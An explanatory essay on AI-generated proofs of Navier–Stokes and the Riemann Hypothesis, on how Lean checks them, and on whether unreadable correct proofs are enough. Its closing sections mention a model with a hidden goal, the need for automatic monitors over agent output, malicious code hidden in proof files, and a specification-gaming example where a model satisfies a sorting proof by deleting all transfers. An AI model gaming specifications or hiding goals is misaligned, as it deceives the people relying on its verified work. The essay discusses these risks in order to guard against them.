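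Some of the four criteria still apply to art in a looser form. Judges come closest to an independent test when they don't know who made a work and don't confer. New audiences and later generations serve as new cases. A critic can point to features that others then notice for themselves, and hostile critics can look for weaknesses. Training a machine to please a panel of judges weakens this evidence, because their approval becomes an objective the machine can exploit.

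In 1700, most Europeans with any power accepted slavery, and a machine that condemned it would have seemed wrong to them. If the truth of a moral claim depended on its audience, as the audience view implies, the machine would actually have been wrong, at least for that audience. Some moral relativists accept this consequence, but many people reject it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what people think.

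People on both sides can still examine a machine's reasons and look for counterexamples. Suppose it proposes always doing whatever saves the most lives. A critic can try to break the rule with a new case, such as a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for his organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, which counts against the rule. But people's reactions to such cases aren't fully independent checks, because people who grew up in the same society may share the same prejudice. A surprising moral claim can survive much argument and still deserve less confidence than a protein that has passed a laboratory test.

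Some effects of a policy can be tested, and audience approval shouldn't replace those tests. From the 1970s, programmes called Scared Straight took American teenagers into prisons, where inmates described life inside to frighten them away from crime. The idea was bold and popular, and a documentary about it won an Academy Award. A review of nine randomised trials later found that the teenagers who took part were more likely to commit crimes than those who didn't. If a machine had invented the programme, people might well have praised its creativity, and only the trials would have shown the error. But even if the trials had found a fall in crime, they couldn't have settled whether it justified deliberately frightening children. The audience view is more plausible for that question, although a moral realist would say that the public could get it wrong too.

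## Is a verified result enough if nobody understands it?

In late 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous conjectures that passed a proof checker before anyone understood them. Few mathematicians dispute that the proofs are correct, but many doubt that a correct proof is enough if nobody understands it.

### What mathematicians learned from Navier–Stokes

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day to describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, offering $1 million for an answer.

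On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which would cost about $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. They produced a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally accept that the proof is correct.

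They thought much less of the manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine, so that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been close to a solution himself, called it "a terribly written paper".

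Buckmaster had hoped that work on the problem would give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. An answer alone provides none of this. But these were opinions about one badly written paper two weeks after it appeared, and Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could still help the field after serious rewriting.

### Seventeen million lines

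On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced without a paper that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the primes below one million. There are 78,498 of them, and a formula that goes back to Gauss predicts about 78,627. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers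 up to x is always less than

√x ln x / (8π)

once x is at least 2,657. For x = 1,000,000 this allows an error of about 550, and the actual error is 129.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He explained that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that he didn't want to post a huge, unreadable document. In his note, he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke.

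Alpöge writes in his note that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler problem and steered the search towards a similar situation for the zeta function. After that, he writes, Claude far outpaced him. Claude's most surprising suggestion was to chain together theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed about √X of them in a row, or about 1,000 when X is one million.

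The result wasn't strange, since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and the concepts don't seem to have been beyond human grasp. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem, although it combines known ideas in a new way. It was hard to read mainly because it was long and written as code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments.

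### How a proof checker works

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to check that computer programs do what they should. Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that the square of every odd number is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. The proof has to supply another whole number m with n² = 2m + 1, and m = 2k² + 2k works:

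(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Finding m takes some thought, but checking it takes only algebra. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step using fixed logical rules. It doesn't matter whether m came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, therefore treat everything outside the kernel as untrusted.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another need not be circular, because a language model is statistical, whereas a proof checker applies rules literally. If the model makes an invalid step, the checker will reject it however plausible it looks.

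### The four criteria

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The communities judged it by four criteria from a Xena Project blog post published eight days before the release, so the criteria could not have been written to suit the proof.

1. **The formal statement is correct.** This rules out a proof of something that only looks like the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, which experts had vetted and which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described in print more than a year earlier.
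2. **The code compiles.** This rules out missing files and steps that Lean can't process. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Lean lets authors redefine basic symbols, so a theorem can look right on the screen and mean something else. Volunteers put the official statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
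4. **The proof is valid.** This rules out a false proof that gets through because of a fault in one checker. Volunteers ran several checkers, in different programming languages, on the exported proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

A Lean proof can compile even if its author has marked an unfinished step with "sorry" or declared an unproved claim to be an axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, scanned the files for such gaps and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the proof, but he published the scripts, and other people got the same results with their own checks.

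The fourth criterion also addresses a recent problem. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean could make a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages are unlikely to share such a bug, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence than agreement between similar language models.

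Some of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, according to Maier. Four days later, Rubinstein reported that a shorter version of the proof, with the same theorems, had passed all six checkers he used. It is hard to see what more evidence for the hypothesis anyone could reasonably ask for.

### What a bare proof is good for

For many purposes, knowing that a theorem is true is enough. Schoenfeld's bound was conditional for 50 years and now holds outright. People can use it without knowing what a theta lift is. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) says that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. *On the Fujii conjectures* (Neroli, November 2026) used the hypothesis for a single Dirichlet L-function to prove one old conjecture about primes and disprove another. Alpöge's theorems cover that function, so the assumption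 is no longer in doubt.

Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify every result. A proof-checking kernel examines every step, so it provides a better guarantee than a referee who reads a long paper once.

The economist Filipe Campante asks whether Navier–Stokes has really been proved if no human can understand the proof. He notes that even Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, found OpenAI's argument hard to follow. But the Lean check is much better evidence of whether the argument is correct than Tao's difficulty, which is evidence of how clear it is. Campante argues more convincingly that experts who can explain such results become more valuable as the results become harder to understand.

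The other side's best argument is that a theorem's truth is often the least interesting thing about it. A mathematician who was already 99% sure of the Riemann Hypothesis gained only about 0.015 bits of Bayesian surprise from learning that it is true, but she might learn far more from why it is true. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that understanding the proof could help mathematicians develop new fields and form new conjectures.

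Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) go further in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to give mathematicians what they need from it. The history of the four-colour theorem supports the claim that correctness isn't necessary. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof, and 11 years later Percy Heawood found a fatal error in it. Yet Kempe's incorrect proof taught people more than many correct ones do, because Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are enough, and the method also helped later mathematicians prove the full theorem.

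### The four-colour precedent

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem in 1976. Their strategy was easy to understand. They drew up a list of local arrangements of countries such that every map must contain at least one of them, then showed that none could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. This ruled out every counterexample, because if there were any, one of them would have to be smallest. But the list had well over a thousand entries, so checking them by hand was impractical.

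Many mathematicians were uneasy, partly because they couldn't easily check the program. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the proof wasn't formally verified until 2005. For almost 30 years, people understood the plan of the proof but had to trust a large computation. With the Riemann Hypothesis, the computation could be trusted within a day, but even the author couldn't explain the whole plan.

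The four-colour theorem also shows that people may never find a simple explanation for a result. In the 1990s, other mathematicians shortened the list to 633 arrangements, but they still needed a computer. Some true statements may have no short proof for anyone to find.

### Digesting a proof

"Proof digestion" is Tao's term for turning a correct but unreadable argument into one people can understand. This digestion has gone quickly so far with the Riemann Hypothesis.

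| Version | Date | Length | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 20 November | About 17 million lines | A checked proof with no explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | A readable account that leaves 13 hypotheses unproved |
| Luke Sernau's Lean code | 25 November | 76,000 or 300,000 lines | A checked proof in a compact or a more readable form |
| Olga Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | A proof that one inequality implies the Riemann Hypothesis |

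Sernau, who works at Anthropic, shortened the proof with colleagues and Claude. More than 99% of the original lines were unnecessary, so the first version's length was a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics was. Even so, 76,000 lines would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea in Rubinstein's account, which is to build mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These properties conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so proving that it is smaller than 1,000 proves that it is zero.

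Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, isolated another part of the argument. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she evaluates a particular weighted sum over primes only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, and adds up the results. The factor 4j³ is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the total behaves like the area under a curve. Holtz proves that if this total never grows faster than about T², where T is the size of the range, the Riemann Hypothesis must be true, because a single zero in the wrong place would push the total above that limit. She doesn't prove that the total stays below the limit, which is the hardest part, so readers still need the Lean proof for that.

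Mathematicians have used a proof checker to work through a difficult proof before. Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, still had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked for help formalising it. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a team under Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is". The team could try a simplification and immediately see whether it worked, much as Sernau's group did.

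Explanations in ordinary language don't have this protection. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems, and Holtz had help from ChatGPT. A group in Zagreb used its own AI platform for an article that srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes as the first to present the whole proof. Root.cz lists two more accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and reports that neither has had a full independent human review. A mistake in one of these texts could mislead readers about why the theorem is true, though it wouldn't make the theorem false.

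Mathematicians have also started to extend some of the machine results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists follow-ups to results that OpenAI released in October. One of those results was a bound, for complex numbers, on how much computation matrix multiplication requires. The paper credits Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam with independently extending it to every number system of a certain kind. This is encouraging, although extending a formal proof doesn't always require understanding all of it.

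The bigger difficulty may be the number of proofs. Dozens of people dropped other work for the Riemann Hypothesis because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. They won't do that for every theorem an AI system proves, and Yates expects that producing proofs may stop being what limits progress in mathematics. Many correct results will then probably go unexplained for a long time, or forever. This may not matter much for most of them, since people have never read most human mathematics closely either.

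Under the Clay Institute's current rules, a machine check alone does not qualify a proof for its prize. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Sciences without a proof checker

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter writes about sciences where no kernel can certify a discovery. He worries that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts that don't match ours, or in a form meant for other AI systems, and that useful results will be "stranded" because no human institution can interpret them.

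Carter argues that discoveries people can't interpret can't be deployed. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests this is too strong. Doctors have prescribed it for about 70 years and still don't fully understand how it works. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. That is true, but patients could benefit from a molecule with a completely alien origin if it went through the same trials. Manufacturers would need to know how to make it, and doctors would need to know the dose and side effects, but nobody would strictly need the theory behind it.

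Understanding is more useful in medicine than in pure mathematics because a trial covers only the patients who took part, whereas a theorem about all whole numbers covers every case. Knowing how a drug works helps a doctor judge whether the trial's result applies to a patient who is pregnant or takes three other drugs. Understanding is also useful for the wireless chips and gravitational-wave detectors that programs have designed without a full explanation, since tests of those designs don't cover every condition either.

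The other reason is that testing can be slow or dangerous. Rubinstein's check of the shortened Riemann proof took five hours on one computer system, and a failed check would have harmed nobody. A drug trial can injure people, so an explanation that helps a laboratory choose which candidates to test is much more valuable there.

Carter wants institutions to build archives for machine findings, along with AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them. He doesn't want to slow AI science down. The work on the Riemann proof is a small example of such a "translation layer", but anyone who doubted an explanation there could compare it with a checked proof. A biologist who doubts a machine's explanation of a disease can only run more experiments, so a fluent but wrong explanation could mislead her for much longer.

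Campante argues that when people accept results because they work, somebody still has to design the tests and decide what counts as passing. Accepting results this way therefore changes what experts do without making them unnecessary.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A checked proof is evidence that a theorem is true, but not about the aims or conduct of the system that found it. A model with a hidden goal can still prove a theorem correctly, just as a dishonest accountant can add up a column correctly.

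Conduct can be far harder to check than correctness, as in the Navier–Stokes case. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about his unpublished work than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using his prompts or proofs, and the Lean code can't settle the question. To find out how the agents behaved, someone would have to examine what they did and wrote. They produced around 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without a break, so people would need automatic monitors even if every token were in plain English.

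A file that contains a correct proof can also contain malicious code. Lean files are programs, and compiling them can run that code. Dozens of volunteers compiled 17 million lines that no person had read in full. To address this risk, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an export that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Maier reports that volunteers also compiled the files on a system isolated from the network. They found nothing wrong, but the precautions were sensible.

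The checker also depends on people getting the statement right. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives several ways this can fail, including statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 2.

Specification gaming can happen with software too. Suppose a bank asks a model for a program that sorts its transfers by date, with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes every transfer and returns an empty list satisfies the theorem, and the kernel would accept the proof. The bank could add a requirement that the output contain the same transfers as the input, but only if somebody noticed that it was missing.

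Nobody could have gamed the Riemann Hypothesis in this way, because people had written its formal statement before the proof existed. Readers had to understand only the five main theorems of the roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's code, along with the definitions behind those five. Claude could write the rest in any form, however strange, without making the main theorems less certain.

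This freedom ends when the theorem's statement itself uses the strange concepts. If a model proved a theorem about a quantity that took ten thousand lines to define, the kernel could confirm every step, but people would not know what the theorem meant until they understood the definition. They could still ask for consequences in terms they already know, such as a prediction about prime numbers or a limit on how hot a reactor can get, and have the kernel check those.
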